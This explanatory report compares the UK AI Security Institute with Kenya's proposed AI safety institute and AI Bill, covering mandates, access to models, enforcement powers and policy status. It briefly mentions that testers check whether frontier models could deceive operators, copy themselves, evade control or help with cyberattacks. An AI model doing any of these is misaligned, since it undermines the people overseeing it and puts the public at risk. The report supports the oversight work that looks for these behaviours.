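# National AI safety institutes: what they check before deployment and how their powers compare

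## What AI safety institutes are and what they test

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) systems and studies their risks, usually without power to license or ban them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. Kenya's government proposed one in July 2026.

Kenya's proposed institute has less in common with the British one than their shared label suggests. Kenya's information ministry wants a Kenya AI Safety Institute (KAISI) to check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before wide deployment, as Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*. A high-risk system is one whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or livelihood, such as software that decides on loans. Ogada lists loan approvals,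 recruitment, healthcare, insurance and government programmes among the services that would face stricter controls.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, examines general-purpose models, which have many uses and include those behind chatbots. It concentrates on the most capable, known as frontier models. Its website says its researchers want to find out how much a model could help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards (such as trained refusals and filters) prevent misuse, and whether it could copy itself or evade attempts to control it. These questions do not cover the fairness of particular uses, such as a bank's treatment of loan applicants.

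### Checking a use and testing a model

Both jobs are forms of pre-deployment assessment, in which a system's maker, its user or an outside body examines it before release or use. The examiner can find out quite different things in each job.

A lender in Nairobi, for example, might want to score loan applicants with software that estimates how likely each person is to default, and refuse anyone who scores below a cut-off. Because the use is fixed, the assessor has definite things to check. They can compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, try to trick the software or break into it, and find out whether a refused applicant can get reasons and a human review. The finding holds for that lender, those applicants and that cut-off, so somebody has to check again if the lender moves the cut-off or sells the software to a bank in another country.

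A frontier model has no single use to check. Its testers ask instead what it could do at worst, including in the hands of someone who wants to cause harm. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, set out four areas for early tests:

- dual-use capabilities, such as helping criminals with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons
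- societal impacts, such as manipulation, privacy harms and biased outputs
- the safety and security of the system, including whether attackers can break its safeguards
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or replicating without their help.

A good result in one kind of assessment is weak evidence of a good result in the other. For example, a model may be useless for making weapons but still lead a lender to refuse sound applicants from one region once it is built into loan software. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports a similar criticism from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who argued that testing a model in isolation is not enough to understand its effects in all the places where people use it. They also thought that developers could game methods such as red-teaming,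 in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave.

In practice the two jobs overlap. Bias was on the British list in 2023, and the idea was that testers would study some societal harms after release, using usage data and incident reports. The Kenyan draft may also give KAISI some of the British institute's work. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes the proposed institute as an independent technical centre for model testing, red-teaming, benchmarking and incident tracking. It separately mentions mandatory impact assessments and independent audits for high-risk deployments. An impact assessment is a written study, made before a system is used, of whom it could harm, how, and what will be done about it. Techpoint Africa's description of the institute differs somewhat from Ogada's, and the balance between the two jobs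 looks unsettled.

Whichever job it does, an institute has to decide whom to question. The provider makes or supplies an AI system, and the deployer uses it. In the loan example, a software firm is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A third company may also be involved if the software firm built its product on that company's general-purpose model. An assessor who questions only the software firm or only the lender will miss information, because the software firm knows what data went into training, while the lender knows who applies, where it set the cut-off and how often its loan officers depart from the score.

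AISI works mainly with the companies that develop models, which suits its job because developers have the technical means to fix what testers find. Responsibility may be spread more widely in Kenya, where Issaias and Khaoma (2026), in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*, expect future legislation to divide liability among developers, deployers, operators, vendors and users.

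### Regulators, standards bodies and auditors

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill of 2026 would create a regulator, the AI Commissioner, with powers to conduct audits, issue enforcement notices and impose fines, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). A Senate committee has recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The British institute has none of these powers. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator", that it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and that its tests do not aim to designate any system as "safe".

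The European Union's AI Office evaluates general-purpose models much as the national institutes do, but unlike them it also enforces a law, the EU AI Act. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes it as the only such body with real regulatory authority.

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), specify how to measure a system's error rate, for example, or what a risk assessment should contain. Other organizations then check whether the standards are met. Safety institutes tend to move into standards work because designing a test involves much of the same work as writing a standard. The US institute is part of the national standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Araujo and colleagues take seriously the complaint that institutes duplicate what standards bodies already do,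 but respond that traditional bodies are often slow and that an institute can add dedicated staff.

Private auditors also test systems, but for a client and usually for a fee. Their authority comes from their reputation or from accreditation. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that AISI help set requirements for such firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify those that meet them. An institute, by contrast, answers to a government and can use secret information. The founding paper argued that only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, testing whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon requires someone who knows what real help would look like. A competent private auditor could check a loan-scoring tool without such knowledge.

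### Why governments kept testing apart from enforcement

Governments had several reasons for giving the institutes no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues emphasise speed. A body that can fine or forbid needs careful procedures to treat everyone fairly and openly, and those procedures slow it down. The first institutes were small and staffed largely by specialists, and they could recruit well-known researchers from industry and academia. Having no regulatory role also kept them out of some of the political fights over regulation.

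No British law obliges developers to hand over unreleased models, so AISI depends on them to grant access voluntarily, which they do more readily because it cannot punish them. Araujo and colleagues suggest that being part of the government also helps, since a company that refuses risks stricter rules later. But this only works while stricter rules seem likely. On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for mandatory independent testing. He warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position gives developers who heard it less reason to fear the consequences of refusing access.

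The most persuasive reason may be that the science is still immature. The founding paper conceded that tests may not find the limits of what a model can do, or show that its safeguards work. A government that licensed models based on such tests would be giving a stronger assurance of safety than its testers could support.

The arrangement has drawbacks. Araujo and colleagues report concerns that testers who rely on developers' goodwill may go easy on them, and that voluntary testing may make a government less inclined to regulate. They add that a single agency with both the experts and the powers might write better rules. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that a voluntary system can't ensure that testers see new models before launch, that developers report incidents, or that anyone acts when a public body and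 a company reach different conclusions about a model's safety. The last gap is the most awkward, because the developer decides what to do if AISI's testers think a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

The case for separation applies only partly to Kenya. It grew out of frontier testing, where a few foreign companies hold the models and the tests are immature. A lender operating in Kenya can't refuse an inspection as easily as an American developer can withhold a model from London, and it already has to comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act. The argument about slow procedures still holds, but the argument about goodwill is much weaker, at least for systems whose provider and deployer are both in the country.

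### How the institutes spread

Britain's institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In November the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments used the occasion to launch their institutes. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute's first task as building ways to test the next year's powerful models before launch, so that developers were not "marking their own homework".

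The summit's participants signed a declaration that focused mainly on highly capable general-purpose models, especially their risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. This largely explains why the institutes that followed worked on frontier models and left loan software to others.

Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Canada and the EU followed, then South Korea and Singapore around a second summit, in Seoul that May. Australia, France and Kenya announced plans. Kenya joined the international network of institutes before the network's first meeting in November 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). It did so well before it had even a draft policy for an institute.

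The early institutes all belonged to high-income countries. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues guessed that a second wave of institutes, more interested in AI's benefits as well as its safety, might appeal to developing countries. Kenya's draft fits that guess fairly well, since much of it is about spreading AI through farming, health and public services. In August 2025, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues) found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa and called for one. Eswatini launched an AI standards centre in October 2026, partly to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*).

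By then the two original institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's science secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute, citing national security and protection from crime. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In the new name of Britain's AISI, "security" refers to threats to the country and its citizens. In the list of things KAISI would check, the word more likely has Segun and colleagues' technical sense of protecting models, data and infrastructure against malicious interference. A loan-scoring tool, for example, can be insecure in the technical sense without threatening national security.

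### Five questions to ask of any institute

Names are a poor guide to what these bodies can do. The answers to five questions are a better one.

1. What is its legal basis? Some bodies have statutory powers, meaning powers that an act of parliament or congress gives them. Others rest on a minister's decision or on agreements with companies, which the next minister or the companies can undo. A policy document is weaker still: Issaias and Khaoma point out that Kenya's draft creates no binding obligations by itself.

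2. Which systems does it cover? An institute may look at frontier models, at high-risk uses, or at whatever developers bring to it. The edges matter as well. The Commons committee worries about models that a developer uses internally before any release, and a test that starts at release comes too late for those.

3. How does it get access? The tester may have a right to the system or may have to ask. It also matters what arrives: the finished product, an early version, the training data, or only the provider's own report.

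4. What follows from a bad result? The consequence could be a private warning, a published report, a delay or a ban. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell. The White House finalised voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities in August 2026, and an official did not immediately explain how anyone would report the results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. In September the framework was still unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

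5. Who can overrule it? A minister, a court or the developer may have the last word, and so, in effect, may another government. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days.

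## What Kenya proposes and what legal force it has

KAISI does not exist yet, and no law gives it any powers. It is proposed in the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy, which the information ministry published for comment in July 2026 and has apparently not adopted. Even if the policy were adopted, KAISI would need an act of Parliament to inspect a lender's records without the lender's consent. The AI bill before the Senate would have someone else assess high-risk systems.

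The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments* (2026) directs readers to the ministry's website for the draft. The details below come from press and legal summaries of the draft. These summaries give KAISI a sentence or two at most, so the draft may contain details about it that they omit.

### KAISI's proposed tasks

Ogada's and Techpoint Africa's accounts of KAISI's job are compatible. Ogada mostly lists things to look for (bias, security and ethical compliance), while Techpoint Africa lists methods. Besides testing and red-teaming models, KAISI would benchmark them (run them on the same tasks and compare the scores) and track incidents by collecting reports of failures once systems are in use.

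The tasks need very different amounts of cooperation from companies. KAISI's staff could benchmark a public chatbot in Kiswahili and try to get dangerous advice out of it without much help from its developer. They couldn't check a lender's scoring software that way, because they would need the software, the cut-off and the records of past applicants, which only the lender and its supplier hold. Incident tracking needs some cooperation, because customers and journalists will report some failures, but the lender will know of others and may prefer to keep quiet about them. Issaias and Khaoma list incident reporting among the obligations that organisations should expect under the proposed framework, which would help if a later law made it binding.

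KAISI's lack of legal powers therefore matters most for the part of its job that Ogada describes, checking high-risk systems, and less for the work that most resembles frontier model testing.

It is also unclear from the summaries whether KAISI would run its own tests on every high-risk system or mainly read other people's reports and test the doubtful cases. Under the draft's separate requirements for high-risk deployments, a lender's new scoring software, for example, might have both the lender's own impact assessment and an outside auditor's report. Reading those reports would take far fewer people than testing every system, but KAISI would then depend on how honest and competent the auditors are.

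### The bodies around it

The draft would place KAISI in a crowded field. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, describes a "hybrid" model in which central bodies set the direction while ministries, regulators and counties do most of the implementing. Only the first of the following bodies exists:

- **The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence.** The Cabinet created it on 30 June 2026, at a meeting that President William Ruto chaired. Its job is to steer the national AI strategy and coordinate policy across government. It is separate from the bodies in the draft.
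- **The Steering Committee.** This would be the top decision-making level under the policy.
- **The National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council.** It would set strategic direction and coordinate AI work across ministries, regulators, universities and companies. Together with the Steering Committee, it would keep a public registry of the AI systems that public bodies use.
- **The secretariat.** An office in the information ministry would handle daily coordination, technical support and the tracking of results.

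CIPIT also mentions technical working groups, but its list of proposed bodies leaves out KAISI. None of the summaries explain whom KAISI would report to, who would appoint its director, or what Techpoint Africa means by "independent". Whether the institute answers to the Council or to the ministry would matter, particularly when it tests the government's own systems.

The Council has a clearer route to legal powers than KAISI. Kambua (2026) reports in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* that section 3.5.1 of the draft commits the government to an AI governance act that would establish the Council and set its powers and functions. Ogada also expects an act and regulations to give the new safeguards legal backing. Neither reports a promise to include KAISI in the act. If the act covers only the Council, KAISI will have to rely on other bodies for any legal authority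 it needs.

KAISI could rely on some of the powers that existing regulators hold. Khusoko (2026), a Kenyan business site, reports that regulators would carry out the policy within their own mandates. For example, KAISI might find that a lender's software rejects too many creditworthy applicants from one county and pass the finding to a regulator that already has power over lenders. Testing would be separate from enforcement, as in Britain, but a body with enforcement powers would receive the results. That regulator would also have to agree to act on another body's tests, and the summaries mention no duty to do so.

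### The Commissioner in the AI Bill

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (Senate Bill No. 4) takes a different approach. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored it, and it had its first reading on 2 April 2026. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the official summary, sets out an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with statutory powers. The Office could:

- inspect premises, systems and records
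- require information from AI providers
- summon people to give evidence
- issue enforcement notices or impose fines.

The Commissioner would assess high-risk systems for compliance with ethical standards and risk-reduction requirements. This is very close to Ogada's description of KAISI. The Commissioner would also carry out audits, monitor systems already on the market, investigate complaints, keep a public register of high-risk systems, and run "sandboxes", in which companies try out systems under supervision. If Parliament passed the Bill and the ministry then set up KAISI, two public bodies would have much the same assessment job, but only the Commissioner could compel assessments.

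The Office and KAISI might have divided the work sensibly, with KAISI running the tests. A Commissioner would need ten years' experience in a relevant field and could have a degree in law or ethics instead of computer science. According to an analysis from the University of Nairobi (2026), this mix of qualifications suggests that the Office is meant to be a governance institution more than a technical inspectorate. Such an office would need somebody to run its tests. The Bill would let the Commissioner delegate powers to a regulator established by an act of Parliament, but an institute based only on a policy would not qualify. The Office could also delegate to "authorized officers", which might have been a way to bring in KAISI's staff.

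#### What companies would have to do

The Bill would require companies to make the first assessment. Providers and deployers of a high-risk system would have to study its risks and its effects on human rights before deployment, and then take measures to reduce the harm. They would also have to keep datasets and documentation, make the system's decisions explainable, and protect it against attack. The Commissioner would write guidelines on all of these duties, including how to detect bias.

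The Commissioner would review the assessments for systems used in the public sector. The Digest mentions no routine review for private ones. A Nairobi lender would therefore assess its own software, deploy it, and hear from the Commissioner only after a complaint, an audit or an inspection. For private companies, this is closer to mandatory self-assessment, with a risk that violations are discovered later, than to official approval.

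The power to require information may not reach a lender that only uses someone else's software, because the Digest describes it as a power over providers. This gap may not matter much, since the Commissioner could still inspect the lender's records or summon its staff.

#### Offences and penalties

Deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, or without the prescribed measures to reduce risk, would be an offence. The maximum penalty would be a fine of five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. The same maximum would apply to deploying a system in the "unacceptable risk" class, breaking the conditions of a sandbox, or failing to assess a system's effects on jobs. Directors and officers who knew of a company's offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

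Failures of disclosure, obstructing the Commissioner, and breaches of ethical guidelines that result in bias, discrimination or harm would carry a lower maximum penalty of a one million shilling fine, six months in prison, or both. This scale is odd because a lender that skips its risk assessment would face a maximum fine five times higher than one that breaches the guidelines and discriminates against applicants as a result. The lower maximum also applies to giving the Commissioner false information, so it would do little to deter a company trying to hide a more serious offence.

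Press accounts of the Bill differ from the Digest. TechCabal's *Kenya moves to criminalise unapproved "high-risk" AI deployment* (2026) quoted a clause forbidding anyone to develop, deploy or operate a high-risk system "without the approval of the commission". It put the maximum prison term at three years and the five-million-shilling fine at about $38,000. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, described a separate AI Authority that would set standards and run sandboxes, and fines that could be a percentage of turnover. The Digest has no commission, approval requirement, separate authority or turnover fines. The reporters may have worked from other versions of the text. The approval requirement is the most important difference, because a company would have to wait for an official's approval, while under the Digest's version it must only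 be able to show that it did its assessment.

#### How independent the Commissioner would be

The Bill describes the Office as independent and sets rules for appointing and removing its Commissioner. The Public Service Commission would interview candidates and send three names to the President. With Parliament's approval, the President would appoint one of them for a five-year term, renewable once. The President could remove a Commissioner only on listed grounds, such as gross misconduct or incompetence, and on the recommendation of the Cabinet Secretary (minister). The Public Service Commission would investigate complaints seeking removal, and the Commissioner could respond.

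This leaves the minister with some influence, including over the regulations that would set the criteria for classifying systems and the procedure for assessing them. But the arrangement still provides much more protection than the summaries of the draft policy describe for KAISI.

### What the Senate committee decided

On 16 October 2026 Ngugi reported that the Senate's Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology had rejected the Bill. The committee thought the penalties were too harsh and the compliance rules too heavy for a young industry. Ngugi found the worry reasonable, since much of Kenya's AI sector consists of startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education, with thin margins and no legal departments. But he said the rejection left the problem the Bill was meant to solve unsolved.

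On 4 December, Whitehead reported a recommendation, probably from the same committee, to drop the Bill for a different reason, that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. Lower fines could meet the complaint reported in October, but waiting for a policy would delay even a mild bill.

A committee's recommendation does not defeat a bill, though this one looks unlikely to pass. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Parliament, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded vote.

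The Digest does not mention KAISI, so the institute loses no powers of its own if the Bill fails, but it does lose the prospect of a Commissioner who could compel companies to hand over systems for testing. For now the proposal rests on a draft policy, the promise of a later act, and whatever existing regulators can do under laws such as the Data Protection Act. Kihaki reported in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government has no dedicated allocation for AI, so the proposal has no budget line.

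Even without a new law, the government could refuse to buy software unless the supplier let KAISI test it first. This would cover diagnostic tools for public hospitals and systems that decide who gets a government benefit, but not software used by private lenders. Hospitals and benefits may be good places for a new institute to start.

### Where the policy stands

The policy is behind schedule. The ministry began drafting it in November 2025 and planned to finish by June 2026, according to *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy* (Chepkorir, 2026). iAfrica reported that KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, was the lead partner and that the British High Commission in Nairobi supported the work. The British involvement may have influenced the institute's name.

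The public consultation ran for two weeks, from 21 July to 4 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation* (2026). Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya opens draft AI policy for public consultation* (2026) reports that the government promised to incorporate the feedback into the final policy.

In September, Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the ICT Security Directorate, said the draft was at the validation stage. He said public participation would begin once the two most senior figures at the Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy had approved it (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). Taken literally, this cannot be right about the July draft, because the ministry had already publicly invited comments on it and at least one organisation had sent some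 in.

Kata may have meant a further round of consultation on a revised draft, or he may have been describing an earlier stage. The first seems more likely, because "validation" often means taking a revised text back to the people who commented on it. Either way, the July consultation has closed, and the policy was still a draft in September. It was probably still unfinished in December, since the Senate committee would have had no reason to wait for a policy the government had already adopted.

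Even once finalized, the policy would not bind anyone by itself, and most of its rules would need further measures to take effect. Press summaries nonetheless describe parts of the draft as "mandatory" and "binding". Khusoko reports that new systems would have to comply once supporting regulations come into force. A lender that ignored the policy before then would break no new law, but would still have to obey existing ones.

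### The five questions applied to KAISI

The table compares KAISI with the Commissioner. "Not described" means the published summaries of the draft policy do not cover the point.

| Question | KAISI under the draft policy | AI Commissioner under the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| What is its legal basis? | None yet; the draft promises an act, but the summaries connect it with the Council | An act, if Parliament passed the Bill |
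| Which systems does it cover? | High-risk systems before wide deployment, and perhaps models more generally | All AI systems, with extra duties for high-risk ones |
| How does it get access? | Not described | Inspections, demands for information and summonses |
| What follows from a bad result? | Not described | Enforcement notices, fines and prosecution |
| Who can overrule it? | Not described | An appeals mechanism that the Office may set up |

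The draft sorts systems by risk and would reach some foreign suppliers, but its coverage is uncertain because "wide deployment" has no obvious threshold. A lender might try its software on 5,000 customers and call it a pilot. If KAISI checks the software only after the pilot, some of those customers may already have been refused loans. If it checks before, it will have less evidence of how the software treats real applicants. The final policy or the act will have to specify when the check happens, or at least set a limit on pilots.

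For companies, the most important unanswered question is probably whether a poor assessment would lead to private advice, a published warning or a ban. The answer will affect how readily they cooperate. Publication would be the easiest consequence to arrange without new powers. The draft already plans a public registry of AI systems in government use, and KAISI's findings could go there, although none of the summaries mention this.

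### Policy before law

The government's case for putting policy before legislation starts with the National AI Strategy of March 2025. As CIPIT summarises it, the strategy calls for a policy and "soft" regulation, with an act to follow as AI matures in Kenya. Sandboxes would supply evidence for the eventual rules and standards. A separate draft policy on data governance warns against fragmented laws without a common framework. Eastleigh Voice reported that John Tanui, the senior civil servant responsible for the AI policy, has presented the task as governing AI responsibly while getting its benefits.

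Some lawyers agree about the timing. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that the Bill arrived while the policy was still being formally drafted, and says several of the Bill's provisions risk overreach, legal uncertainty and harm to innovation. But the government's own position was not always consistent. In July, Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, described the government's approach as including a dedicated bill and tighter cybercrime law.

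The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a civil society organisation, sent the ministry a critical submission in August. Its first complaint was that the draft promised a governance act without acknowledging a similar bill already before the Senate, as Kambua explains. CIPESA feared duplication and contradictory rules. That problem will largely go away if the Senate follows its committee's advice.

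CIPESA doubted that the proposed Council would be independent enough. It wanted the Council to report directly to Parliament and to have explicit powers to carry out audits, demand information and enforce the rules, among others. The Bill would have given the Commissioner most of these powers, with an annual report that reached Parliament through the minister. Without the Bill, no proposed AI body has them on paper, so CIPESA's complaint about powers will become more serious. CIPESA was criticising the Council, not KAISI, but a Council with power to obtain information could do so on KAISI's behalf.

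The submission also asked for mandatory human rights and gender impact assessments for high-risk systems, and for a civil society seat on the Steering Committee. It argued for oversight before deployment, citing a 2025 High Court ruling on the Worldcoin iris-scanning project. It warned that many Kenyan institutions lack resources, so the government should be realistic about what it can enforce. This warning is somewhat at odds with the request for more powers, since a body that can audit everyone but has few auditors may not deter anyone.

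The case for waiting to set detailed rules is fairly strong. Nobody in Kenya has yet run the kind of assessment that KAISI would carry out, and a law that fixed the tests now might fix the wrong ones. The case for waiting to grant access is much weaker. An assessor can make good use of a lender's refusal records before anyone has agreed on the right measure of bias, and will probably choose a better measure after seeing them. Parliament could pass a short act that let KAISI or the Council request systems and records, and leave the standards and penalties for later. Waiting also has drawbacks, because lenders and employers are already using AI, the policy has missed its June date, and a general election is due in August 2027. Until an act passes, KAISI would have to persuade private companies to give it access.

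## Mandate, access and powers of the UK AI Security Institute

AISI has no legal power over developers, but leading American developers have regularly let it test their models before release. That access broke down for a few weeks in September 2026, during a long debate over whether Parliament should give it a legal basis.

### Place in government

AISI is a team inside a government department and was not created by an act of Parliament, so a prime minister can move, rename or close it without a vote. Andy Burnham moved it in July 2026, soon after taking office. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* says he broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI, and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for AI strategy and the public sector's use of AI moved with it.

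Kanishka Narayan remains AI minister. He now attends Cabinet and leads a new AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Henry de Zoete is AISI's director. Adam Beaumont still held the post in December 2025, when he wrote the annual review on its website.

Being close to the prime minister should help when a finding needs quick action, but it does less to help Parliament question the institute. Byrne (2026), chair of the Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete in the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that MPs had waited almost two months for an answer to their request to meet AISI. The date AISI then offered fell in a recess. No statute requires AISI to report annually, whereas Kenya's AI Bill would have required an annual report from the Commissioner.

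### Which risks it covers, and whether bias is one

Peter Kyle's statement renaming AISI in February 2025 is still the fullest public account of its remit. It lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and said AISI would test models from any country, whether open or closed. A ministerial answer in October 2025 added risks from autonomous systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) also mentions safeguards and models' influence on people.

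Kyle said that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that his department dealt with those issues through its work on AI assurance and a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He did not explicitly forbid work on bias, but in practice this leaves it outside the remit. Kyle also said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had, which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs among the early tests.

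Existing regulators and the courts are mostly responsible for dealing with AI bias in Britain. If a British lender's scoring software rejected sound applicants because of their ethnicity, equality and data protection law would apply, and AISI would probably not be involved. Narayan defended this approach in February 2026, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). When Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block a system before deployment, his main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions. He said that in most other areas, regulators assess compliance after release.

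Britain therefore has no single body that does the main job proposed for KAISI.

### How AISI gets models before release

At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, developers first agreed to submit new models for testing. In 2024, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that some developers had not given access, according to Computer Weekly. WiredGov reported that the committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that failed to submit a model.

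By 2026 access was much better. On 8 July Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee, in evidence for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He did not tell MPs what the developers had bound themselves to provide. Someone drafting a similar agreement would find the missing terms useful: how much notice the tester gets, which version of the model it receives, and who can delay publication.

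#### How early

Narayan said AISI got a first look "well before deployment", but did not say how many days before. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, gave two counterexamples. AISI could not verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee a fuller account.

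They may both have been right, because AISI can learn a good deal about what a model can do without testing the exact safeguards that the public gets. If a developer changes its filters between the test and the release, AISI's finding about how easily people can get round them applies to a version that nobody uses.

#### How deep

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary for levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the replies. With white-box access, a tester can examine the model's internal workings. Grey-box access falls between the two.

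AISI sometimes gets more access than an ordinary customer. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in July 2026 AISI ran cyber tests with the developers' filters against hacking requests turned off. This lets testers measure what the model can do separately from how well the filters block it. Narayan did not tell the business committee whether AISI ever gets white-box access.

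#### Who publishes

Some of AISI's findings appear in the safety cards that developers issue with their models, though developers write the cards and presumably have a large say in how much of AISI's work to include. AISI also publishes its own reports, including the Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on two years of testing, and it has reported unwelcome results about named models. In April 2026 its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). This is some evidence that testers who rely on developers' goodwill will still publish unwelcome findings, though outsiders can't see what AISI has chosen to leave out.

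### When developers withhold a model

In May, Narayan told the Commons that Anthropic had engaged with AISI before deploying Claude Mythos (Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange). In September, Anthropic did not submit the successor, Mythos 5.1, to AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributed this to the White House's request that American agencies see new models first. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

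On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test these models either, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

The White House dropped its request in October. American developers can now share models with AISI again without defying their government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. They are still not required to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, but they seem to count from the first press report of the request, so the real gap was probably longer.

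AISI has few options when a developer declines to give it access. It can tell ministers, say so in public, or wait and test the released product as a customer. Stan reported that De Zoete had acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model. Waiting would not have helped in that case, because only American organisations could get the model.

MPs on the science committee had already warned in July that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

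### What follows from a finding

AISI passes its findings to the developer, which can then strengthen its safeguards. It also shares them with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Even if the developer ignores the advice, a warning that a new model is good at breaking into a certain kind of system gives the people who run such systems time to repair them.

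Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* points out that AISI cannot compel a developer to take its advice. When Maynard asked Narayan whether Britain could stop a model from being released, Narayan conceded that it could not, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models either.

In the May exchange, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images after its release. Narayan replied that a number of those images were illegal under existing law. The case is a slightly unfair test of AISI, which is mainly concerned with other harms, but it shows how little a testing body can do about a harm that depends on the developer's choices. When Narayan described AISI's access in July, he named three companies, and Grok's maker, xAI, was not among them.

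### The argument over statutory powers

In a report of 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release, and intervene after finding harm. It praised AISI's technical ability but said AISI depended on companies' cooperation and was cut off from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

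Ministers had been turning down similar ideas for a year. In July 2025 a minister was asked whether the government would give the AI Security Institute statutory powers, and answered that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan made a fuller case to the business committee, five days before the Ada Lovelace report came out. He said the important thing was that Britain could assess models before deployment, which it could do because AISI was good at its job. He knew of no country outside the United States that was getting models before release because a statute required it. He was "not at all ruling out" a statutory footing, but wanted anyone proposing one to show that it would improve on the results.

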